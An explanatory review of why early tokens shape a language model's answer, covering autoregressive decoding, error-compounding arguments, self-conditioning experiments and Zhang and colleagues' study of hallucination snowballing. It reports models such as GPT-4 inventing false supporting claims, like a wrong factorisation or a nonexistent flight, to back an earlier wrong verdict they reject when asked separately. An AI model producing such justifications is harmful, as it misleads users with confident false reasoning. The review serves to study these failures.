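# Early-token errors and snowballing hallucinations in language models, and whether inserting "Wait" repairs them

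## How does a language model write, and can it take back a word?

A language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, computing each new piece from everything already written. If it makes a mistake near the start of an answer, it computes the rest from text that includes the mistake. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduces an experiment on such errors with an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model that year. Asked whether 9,677 is a prime number, GPT-4 answered that it is not, and then gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as proof. But 13 × 745 is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.

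The model gave its verdict before it had written out any arithmetic. By the time it wrote the factorisation, only a false one could support the verdict it had already given.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token can be anything from a single character to a full word, and in English it averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Spaces and punctuation count too. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Models can also split the same text differently. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says the same text takes about 30 percent more tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so "an error at token 50" may not refer to the same place in two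 models' answers. A short word such as "No" is usually a single token, so a model can commit to an answer to a hard question in one step.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest as a loop that starts with some text, chooses the next token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. The loop ends when the chosen token means "stop" or the answer reaches a length limit. This is called autoregressive generation, and the part of an answer already written at a given point is called its prefix.

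The rule for choosing a token is separate from the model that computes the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws one in proportion to its probability, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one run in five. Between the two sits a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to sum to 1. A low temperature sharpens the differences between tokens, a high one flattens them, and in the limit of zero the result is greedy decoding. (Not every developer still has this dial: Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns an error when a request sets a temperature.)

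### What one token changes

Write x for the prompt, y for an answer of n tokens, and y_<t for the tokens that come before position t. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y_<n) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any sequence. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trained model's factors only approximate the true ones, so each draw can introduce some error. The first token appears to the right of the bar in every factor except its own, so it can affect the probability of every later token.

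The toy example below shows the consequence when a user asks a model whether 9,677 is prime. All the probabilities are invented, and each continuation stands for a string of many tokens.

| First token | Its probability | What follows | Probability after that first token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.6 | "it equals 13 × 745" | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| No | 0.6 | a second false factorisation | 0.3 | 0.18 |
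| No | 0.6 | a third false factorisation | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| No | 0.6 | a correction, ending in "it is prime" | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Yes | 0.4 | "it has no divisor except 1 and itself" | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Yes | 0.4 | a mistaken retraction, ending in "it is not prime" | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Before the first token, the chance of an answer that ends correctly is 0.06 + 0.38, or 44 percent. It falls to 10 percent if the model samples "No" and rises to 95 percent if it samples "Yes". The model's parameters, and whatever knowledge of arithmetic they hold, are the same in both cases, but the first word changes the probability distribution for every token after it.

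In this example, greedy decoding picks "No" because its probability is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the other word. It then picks the most likely continuation and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.24. The most probable answer overall begins with the other word and has a probability of 0.38. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable sequence, or the best one by other standards. Lowering the temperature would not help either, because it makes "No" more likely, with a probability of about 0.69 at T = 0.5.

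### Deleting and correcting

"Taking back" a word can mean deleting it, as a person can when typing, so that it no longer affects the text. It can also mean correcting it afterward, as a person must when speaking, in which case the listener has heard both the original word and the correction.

A standard language model, like a speaker, cannot take back a word. It can add tokens but not erase them, which is why Gat and colleagues call left-to-right generation "irrevocable". The closest it comes to deletion is when a text exceeds the maximum length the model can read. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) defines the process so that the model then uses only the last K tokens. This doesn't help repair mistakes, because it drops the oldest tokens whether they are right or wrong, and it never happens in a short answer.

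A model can, however, always add a correction. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a model that takes over an answer after a device has spoken the opening words. One prompt instructs the model, if the opener needs correcting, to start a new line with "Correction:" and state the right content in one sentence. GPT-4 could likewise have written, after its false product, that 13 × 745 is 9,685 and that the number in question is prime.

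A wrong token still affects what the model writes after a correction, because the next token's probability depends on the prompt, the error and the correction together. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the computation for each new token can draw on every earlier position in the text. Training determines how the model uses that earlier text. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that each token in the training text serves twice, once as a target to predict and once as context for predicting what follows. In most human writing, an answer that opens with "No" goes on to give reasons for "No", and a model that has learned to continue such text well will tend to do the same. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this happens in GPT-4 because the word it has committed to stays in the context, and a coherent justification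 has to fit that word.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that a model cannot roll back an early local error, which may therefore spread through the rest of its reasoning. The model indeed cannot roll back the error if that means deleting it. But the error does not have to spread, because the factorisation allows the probability of a correct ending to be close to 1 after a good correction. In the toy table, the correction itself is rare. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models write one and how often it works.

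Some researchers have modified the standard design so that a model can do more than append tokens. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace to the model's possible actions, and the models in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) can produce a token that specifies how many of the preceding tokens to delete. Gat and colleagues trained a model to revisit a small window of recent tokens and replace any for which a different token now looks more likely. The model in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) only appears to delete text. It emits a reset token after an unsafe passage, and the software hides everything up to that point from the user, but the passage remains in the model's context while it writes the replacement.

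### The ideal response, and two ways to miss it

To say that an early token made an answer worse, we need a better answer to compare it with. We use the ideal response, which is the best answer the model could have produced to the same prompt, as judged by a stated grader.

"Could have produced" needs a limit, since random sampling gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. A practical limit is to draw a fixed number of answers and check whether any is correct. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model with freely available parameters, attempt each problem from the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times. On average, 26.7 percent of attempts were correct, but at least one attempt succeeded on 43.3 percent of the problems. On the problems that the model solved at least once, therefore, about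 38 percent of its attempts still failed. The model could have produced a correct answer in those cases, though these figures alone cannot show whether an early token was to blame for the failures. On the other problems, all 32 attempts failed, but a larger number of attempts might have included a correct answer.

The grader in that test compared only the final answer with the known solution, so a lucky guess would have counted as ideal. A person or another model has to grade an essay or a piece of advice, so "best" depends on that grader's preferences. If a question is beyond a model's ability, the ideal response may still be wrong, because it is only the best answer the model could have given.

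An answer can fall short of the ideal because one of its tokens is false, as GPT-4's verdict was. Finding that token takes care, because one mistake produces others. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses a second model to pick out only the tokens that make a step wrong independently of earlier errors. In its example, a model solving a word problem in binary has written 11 × 1111 = 12221. The 1111 is a mistake, since the step needed 1100. But 12221 would be wrong even if 1111 had been right, because it is the decimal product and binary has no digit 2. If the model had written 101101, the correct binary product of 11 and 1111, the result would have been wrong only because of the earlier mistake.

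A token can also be correct and still lead to a worse line of reasoning. Suppose a geometry problem allows a short argument from symmetry and a long calculation with coordinates. An answer that begins by placing the figure on a grid has stated nothing false, but it now needs a page of algebra, which leaves more room for mistakes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and Zhou that is consistent with this, which found that continuing greedily from each of several probable first tokens uncovers lines of reasoning that ordinary greedy decoding misses.

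Many deviations do no harm. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of a deviation depends on how the answer is judged. If the answer must match a target token for token, a single different token makes it wrong, even if that token is a synonym, and nothing written later can correct it. If the answer only has to match the target's meaning, a synonym is acceptable, and a deviation does harm only when the model can no longer reach that meaning from what it has already written.

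### Turns, prefilling and reasoning

A chat is also one long sequence of tokens. In the usual format, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, messages from the user and the assistant (the model) alternate, special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and the assistant's turn stays open while the model writes. The user's words and the model's own earlier words are all to the right of the bar in the formula, along with the special tokens that tell them apart.

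Because the model's unfinished turn is only text, someone else can write the beginning of it, which is called prefilling. The tools in *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of examining models, can make a response begin with a given text, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique to developers for purposes such as skipping preambles or setting the output format. An experimenter can use it to begin an answer with "No, 9,677 is not prime" and see how the model continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text inserted in the model's reasoning, in its visible answer and in an earlier turn, and reports that some recent models sometimes identify such text as not their own.

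Prefilling has become less widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Sonnet models, and Claude Fable 5.1 return an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that do not support it either. Outside researchers who want to plant a mistake in an unfinished answer must therefore rely largely on older commercial models or on models they can download and run themselves.

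A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought routinely. The model produces these steps as ordinary tokens, using the same loop. Users often do not see them. OpenAI describes its models' internal reasoning tokens as separate from the answer text, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaves its reasoning out of the response unless a developer asks for a summary. In many reasoning models, a special marker ends the reasoning and opens the answer. The model produces this marker like any other token, so software can also insert it early or block it, as budget forcing does.

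A reasoning model can make GPT-4's mistake and correct it before answering. In its reasoning, it can write that 9,677 is not prime, multiply 13 by 745, get 9,685, and change its verdict. It then produces the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the word "prime". A reader who sees only the answer doesn't see the error, but the first verdict was in the context for every later token.

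## Do small errors compound until a long answer must fail?

The longer an answer is, the more chances a model has to write a wrong token that it cannot delete. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, concludes from this that autoregressive language models are "doomed". He pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if none of them does, so

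P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 percent, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about 37 percent. At 1,000 tokens the chance is 0.004 percent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life of about 0.69/e tokens, so the chance of being correct halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent and every 700 if e is 0.1 percent. On his slide, LeCun also calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

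### What the formula assumes

The algebra is right, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. Miranda lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model that has made an error never recovers. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun (2025) added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide. His slides for *World Models*, a lecture he gave at Brown University in April 2026, don't include the formula, but in them he still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

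Independence actually matters less than it seems. By the chain rule, the chance of an answer with no errors at all is exactly

P(no error) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where e_t is the chance of an error at position t when everything before it is correct. This holds whether or not errors influence each other, because it never looks past the first one. The product shrinks toward zero if e_t stays above some fixed value, however small. It levels off if e_t falls fast enough: with an error rate of 1 percent divided by t², about 98 percent of answers would be faultless at any length.

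The assumption that a model can't recover from an error matters more, and whether it holds depends on what counts as an error. The argument works only if errors are both common and impossible to correct. LeCun defines e as the probability that a token "takes us outside of the set of correct answers". If the grader accepts answers that correct themselves, the false statement "No, 9,677 is not prime" is still inside that set, because the model can retract it. Errors are unrecoverable under this definition, but only because it excludes every mistake the model could still correct. If e instead covers all mistakes, it is larger, but (1 − e)ⁿ is then the chance of an answer with no mistakes, and many answers that contain mistakes are still correct.

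### Training on someone else's prefixes

An older reason to expect that mistakes will often be final comes from how models are trained. In standard training, a model learns to predict each token of an existing text, usually one that a person wrote. Whatever the model predicts, its next prediction starts from the true text, a method called teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, nobody corrects its wrong tokens, so it has to continue from prefixes unlike those it trained on. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

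Robotics has the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example by steering a car as a human driver did. The human stayed in the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If the program drifts there, it has few examples to copy and may steer badly again. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the program's shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

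The square arises because a longer task gives the program more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterward. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations the expert encountered. Over T steps it has T chances to make a first mistake. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, which is about T/2 steps on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore up to about T × ε × T/2, which is proportional to T²ε.

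For ε = 0.1 percent and 100 steps, a program that returned to familiar situations after each mistake would average 0.1 mistakes, while one that never returned would average about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these averages to 0.2 and about 19.

This is a worst-case limit, and a program that can return to its lane does better. Ross and Bagnell also proposed training the program over several episodes in which it acts for itself, so that it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes while learning. With enough of this practice, the limit on the number of mistakes becomes roughly linear instead of quadratic.

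*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to language generation. It reports that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which lowers the quality of the generated text, and that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, fails to capture the effect. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token of an existing text, so it could improve without the model getting any better at continuing from its own mistakes.

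It is less clear how far this applies to current models, because they are no longer trained only to predict existing text. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. During this training, the model continues from many of its own wrong prefixes and earns more reward when it recovers.

### A model that can recover

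Recovery changes the arithmetic a great deal. Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a model of two states, on track and off track. At each step, an answer that is on track leaves it with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If p is the current chance of being on track, the chance one step later is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × r

This stops changing when as much probability leaves the track as returns to it, that is, when p × e = (1 − p) × r. Solving for p gives r/(e + r). An answer that starts on track approaches this value as it gets longer, and after n steps its chance of being on track is

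r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, the expression reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows the results for e = 1 percent.

| Steps | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 1% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 83% |

With a 5 percent chance of recovery per step, an answer that goes off track stays there for 20 steps on average. That is still enough recovery to keep the answer on track 83 percent of the time at either 100 or 1,000 steps, so extra length makes almost no difference.

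The chance that none of the 100 steps goes wrong is still 37 percent, whatever the value of r. The 83 percent is the chance that the answer is on track at step 100, even if it went wrong earlier and recovered. The 83 percent is the relevant figure for a mathematics problem with one final number, but a legal contract needs every clause to be right, so the 37 percent applies there unless the model can go back and edit.

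The two-state model has assumptions too. It treats r as constant, so an answer that has been wrong for 50 steps recovers as easily as one that went wrong a moment ago. It also assumes that the answer has room to recover, and a model that gives a false verdict and stops has none. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to real success rates at different lengths, for models paired with a verifier, such as a program that checks each line of a proof. The post gives no results. In such a system, moreover, part of r would come from the verifier, which can reject a bad step and have the model try again. (Experiments that write a mistake into a model's answer come closer to measuring the model's own r.)

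### Whether past errors cause new ones

Even if a model can recover, its mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task made of very easy steps. They gave the models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gave one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

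All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, a model's chance of having made no mistakes would not fall below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate e was not constant.

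The drop could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored a turn as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so a planted mistake did not automatically make later turns count as failures.

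Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors increased. Since the length was the same each time, the errors themselves must have caused the additional drop, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same source as a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, since a history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples.

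Larger models handled length better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Reasoning prevented self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or the models may have avoided the effect because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers, which would help protect them. Models without this reinforcement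 learning still self-conditioned when prompted for a chain of thought, so writing out steps was not enough by itself.

These errors were in earlier turns of a conversation, whereas an early-token error is in the answer the model is still writing. A reasoning model that ignores its old answers might still rely on a wrong line in its current reasoning. The task is also artificial. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 percent of the failures on the general-assistant test GAIA, 33 percent on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48 percent on the household simulation ALFWorld. They caution that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is a matter of judgment.

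### A mistake that persists without spreading

A wrong value can also persist for a long time without causing new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking off. For each record, the model had to write several items, including the number of records so far and the sum of two integers, and flag any record it had already seen.

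The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but the model got worse at spotting duplicates as the ledger grew. Its chance of a first such error rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second, partly because some later duplicates repeated records from much further back. One error rate can thus stay at zero while another rises, even for the same model on the same task, so no single value of e describes both.

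Serval then deliberately introduced an error shortly after step 100 by changing the counter in one of the model's own lines to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number. Under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, each of those later steps would count as correct even though every total was wrong. In the two-state model, this corresponds to r = 0 with no self-conditioning. The instructions asked the model to carry the previous value forward, so this is weak evidence that it would overlook a mistake it had reason to question.

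When a message before each record stated the last valid count, the model returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every record and supplied the true count once, after the first error. The irrelevant text broke the counter in 15 of 20 runs. After the reminder, the counter stayed correct to the end in four of those 15, relapsed after at least five correct steps in four, and never became correct in five. In the other two, it was right only briefly or the run ended too soon to tell. So r varies for the same model, depending on whether and how often the context contains the information needed for a correction.

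### The reply that few tokens matter

Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that e is the same everywhere. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. They argue that errors concentrate in a small number of "key tokens", which settle a fact or a logical step, and they replace LeCun's formula with one that has two error rates:

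P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens in an answer of n tokens. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the others are never wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. LeCun's formula with e = 1 percent gives 0.004 percent.

That is a large difference, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens make up a constant share of the text. At 10,000 tokens, 500 would be key, and the chance of a correct answer would be below 1 percent. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k has an upper limit, because even a book rests on a limited number of crucial facts, reliability levels off. The other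 tokens must also be almost perfect. An error rate of just 0.01 percent on each of them lowers the chance to 37 percent after about 10,000 tokens.

The measurements that they cite in support come from other researchers and do not test the formula directly. One study found that only about 9 percent of tokens became noticeably easier to predict when the model could see distant context. This identifies tokens that depend on distant text, which may not be the tokens where models go wrong. It is also a share of the text, and a constant share is the case in which exponential decay continues. (Other studies have tried to locate the decisive tokens by changing them.)

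Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a result in which taking a majority vote over several sampled answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. They say that such gains would be impossible if errors accumulated independently in each answer. But voting can work with independent errors. If 37 of 100 answers are right and the other 63 are spread over many different wrong numbers, the right number still gets the most votes.

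Their claim that errors cluster is better supported, since the self-conditioning results also suggest it. Clustering makes LeCun's formula too pessimistic if e is an average over all tokens. Suppose that 1 token in 100 is wrong on average, but errors come in runs of five. A new run then starts only about once in 500 tokens, so about 82 percent of 100-token answers contain no error, compared with 37 percent if the errors were scattered independently. The answers that do go wrong are worse, because each contains several errors.

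Even with LeCun's assumptions, the formula allows for long answers if e is small enough. Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success drops to one half. This is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test lets the model complete ten times as many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could add up 2,176 dictionary entries in a single turn and get the total right at least 80 percent of the time when it reasoned first. If it never corrected itself, its error rate must have been about 0.01 percent per addition. If its error rate was higher, it must have been catching some of its mistakes. Either way, the 1 percent error rate usually used to illustrate the formula is far too high for that task.

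### Faults that training puts there

These error models all assume that a language model has learned to predict the next token well and occasionally makes a mistake. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan questioned this assumption in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They distinguish errors that accumulate during generation from faults that the model acquires during training, when it is given only correct prefixes. A fault from training can make the model badly wrong at a particular token even when everything before it is correct.

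Their example is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outward from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the centre and the endpoint of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to that endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which path leads to the endpoint, for instance by tracing back from the endpoint. After that, each point has only one possible successor, which the model can look up in the list.

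During training, however, the prefix always contains the correct path so far. The model soon learns to predict every step but the first by looking up the successor of the last point. Those later steps then no longer train it to trace the whole path, and the first step alone is too weak a signal. At test time, the model picks a path more or less at random and follows it without error, usually to the wrong endpoint. With five paths, it succeeds about one time in five.

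In the product above, e₁ is 80 percent and every later e_t is close to zero. A longer path doesn't make the result worse, because errors don't accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure both in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of network. The models could solve the puzzle when they had to write the path backward from the endpoint, which makes every step a simple lookup. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the correct ones in between also helped in some cases.

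These two failures need different repairs. A model that makes occasional errors needs a way to detect and correct them, while one that never learned to make the first choice needs different training or a format that lets it work through the problem before choosing. GPT-4's answer about 9,677 resembled the star puzzle in that the hardest decision came in the first word and the easier text followed.

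## What is hallucination snowballing, and what did the first experiment show?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had given its false factorisation of 9,677 because it didn't know whether 13 divides the number. They asked it in a new session whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, and it correctly answered that it is not. They call this pattern hallucination snowballing.

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. A snowballed hallucination is a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier false statement, even though it rejects the claim when asked about it separately. This rejection distinguishes snowballing from ignorance. If GPT-4 had also said in the new session that 13 divides 9,677, the factorisation would have been an ordinary mistake.

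### Why a yes-or-no question can trap a model

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions. The first is that the model states its answer before explaining it. People usually answer yes-or-no questions this way, and models learn the format from them. In the experiment, GPT-4 began 95.67 percent of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, began 98.40 percent that way. In many of the other answers, the model committed to a position within a few tokens, for example with "There is no record of a U.S. Senator".

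The second condition is that finding the answer takes more consecutive steps than the model can perform before it writes its first token. A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. To find out whether a chain of flights connects two cities, for instance, you need to know where one flight lands before you can look for the next. A longer chain needs more steps, but the number of layers stays the same. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because the model passes through its layers again for every new token and can use what it has already written.

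The formal version relies on a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve, in a single step, only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however large the input. If a widely believed conjecture is true, finding routes through a network is not in this class. For prime numbers, the argument also depends on the assumption that no program can test whether a number is prime using only a tiny amount of memory.

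This proof concerns growing inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note that it applies only above a certain level of difficulty. Their own questions may not be that hard. They used primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and there are only 2,094 of these, few enough for a large model to memorise. Their flight puzzles can be solved by tracing two flights backward from the destination. The questions about senators mainly require recall, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the proof covers them. The proof also gives no reason to expect results worse than guessing, which would get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

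### Fifteen hundred questions and a second session

The experiment used three sets of 500 questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of them. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no. Because every question in a set had the same correct answer, a wrong answer would come with a specific false claim to check, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a nonexistent flight.

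One flight question shows how the two stages worked. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of flights and asked whether a series of them goes from F to I. GPT-4 said yes and gave the route F, H, K, G, B, I. The list included every flight on that route except the one from K to G. In the second stage, the researchers started a new session, supplied the same list and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. GPT-4 replied that there was no direct flight between them.

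They ran the tests in April and May 2023. GPT-4 answered 16.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 39.87 percent, averaged over the three sets. Whenever either model was wrong, it gave a justification. In the second stage, GPT-4 rejected 87.03 percent of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 67.37 percent.

| Questions | Correct answer | GPT-3.5: wrong answers | False claims it then rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | False claims it then rejected |
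|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | No | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | No | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

(The paper prints 68.6 percent for GPT-3.5 on senators, but its counts give 64 percent, which would lower the model's average to about 66 percent.)

The results behind the averages differed widely between the sets. In the new session, GPT-3.5 rejected almost all of its invented flights but accepted most of its false factorisations. So, by the definition above, most of its mistakes about primes were not snowballed.

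In the version published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added Llama-2-70B-chat, whose parameters are freely available. It got two thirds of the questions wrong and rejected 93.67 percent of its false claims. They also reran the tests on the OpenAI models in March 2024. GPT-4's error rate had fallen from 83.4 to 75.9 percent, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 60.1 to 88.6 percent. Both models rejected more than 90 percent of their false claims.

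These results show that models write claims they would reject elsewhere, but not that the first word causes this. Checking one flight may be easier than composing a whole route without a mistake. Isolating the effect of the answer's opening requires changing it while keeping the question the same, which can be done with prefilling.

### Postponing the verdict, and sampling differently

If an early verdict causes the errors, having the model reason first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, and GPT-3.5's fell from 902 to 141. GPT-4's snowballed errors fell from 1,086 to 55, though they made up a slightly higher share of its wrong answers than before, about 95 percent.

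In one of the remaining failures, the initial error came in the middle of GPT-3.5's reasoning instead of in a verdict at the start. It wrote that three flights left a certain city, although there were only two, and then invented a third to complete the list. In a separate session, it correctly stated that this flight did not exist.

The step-by-step prompt both delays the verdict and gives the model more computation before it answers, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the improvement. The prompt didn't help Llama-2-70B-chat, whose average error rate was 67 percent with and without it.

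Even the models that the prompt had helped made errors again on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues combined three problems in each question, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator who attended Princeton. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 57 percent of these questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60 percent wrong. GPT-4 rejected an average of 78 percent of its resulting false claims, and GPT-3.5 rejected an average of 67 percent. Zhang and colleagues read the answers and found that the models were again committing to an answer too early.

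A model can also ignore an instruction to reason step by step. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. The instruction raised the March 2023 version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. The June version usually skipped the reasoning, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters. Its accuracy was 51.1 percent with the instruction and 51.0 percent without it.

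Raising the temperature hardly changed the results. GPT-4's error rate was 83.4 percent at temperature 0 and 81.7 percent at 0.9, and it still rejected about 85 percent of its false claims. This would be expected if the model gave the wrong verdict a much higher probability than the right one, because a moderate rise in temperature would then rarely change which verdict it sampled.

Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and retains those with the highest total probability, so it can abandon an opening that leads only to unlikely continuations. In the toy example about 9,677, it could have found the correct answer that greedy decoding missed. Zhang and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-70B-chat with ten partial answers at a time. Errors about primes fell from 49.6 to 35.2 percent, but errors about senators rose from 53.0 to 73.0 percent, and the average over the three sets did not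 change. Because beam search looks for the most probable answer, it cannot help when the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to a true one.

### Would a habit of saying "No" give the same result?

Almost every question in the second stage is about a false claim, so a model that always answered "No" would appear to recognise all its mistakes. The usual safeguard is to mix in true claims, such as real flights from the list, and count how often the model wrongly rejects them. Neither version of the paper includes this control.

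A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows that a share k of its claims are false, and for the rest it replies "No" with probability b. It then rejects a share

R = k + (1 − k) × b

of the claims. With R at 87 percent, as for GPT-4, k is 87 percent if b is zero. But k falls to 74 percent if b is 50 percent, and to 35 percent if b is 80 percent. Without true claims in the test, b is unknown.

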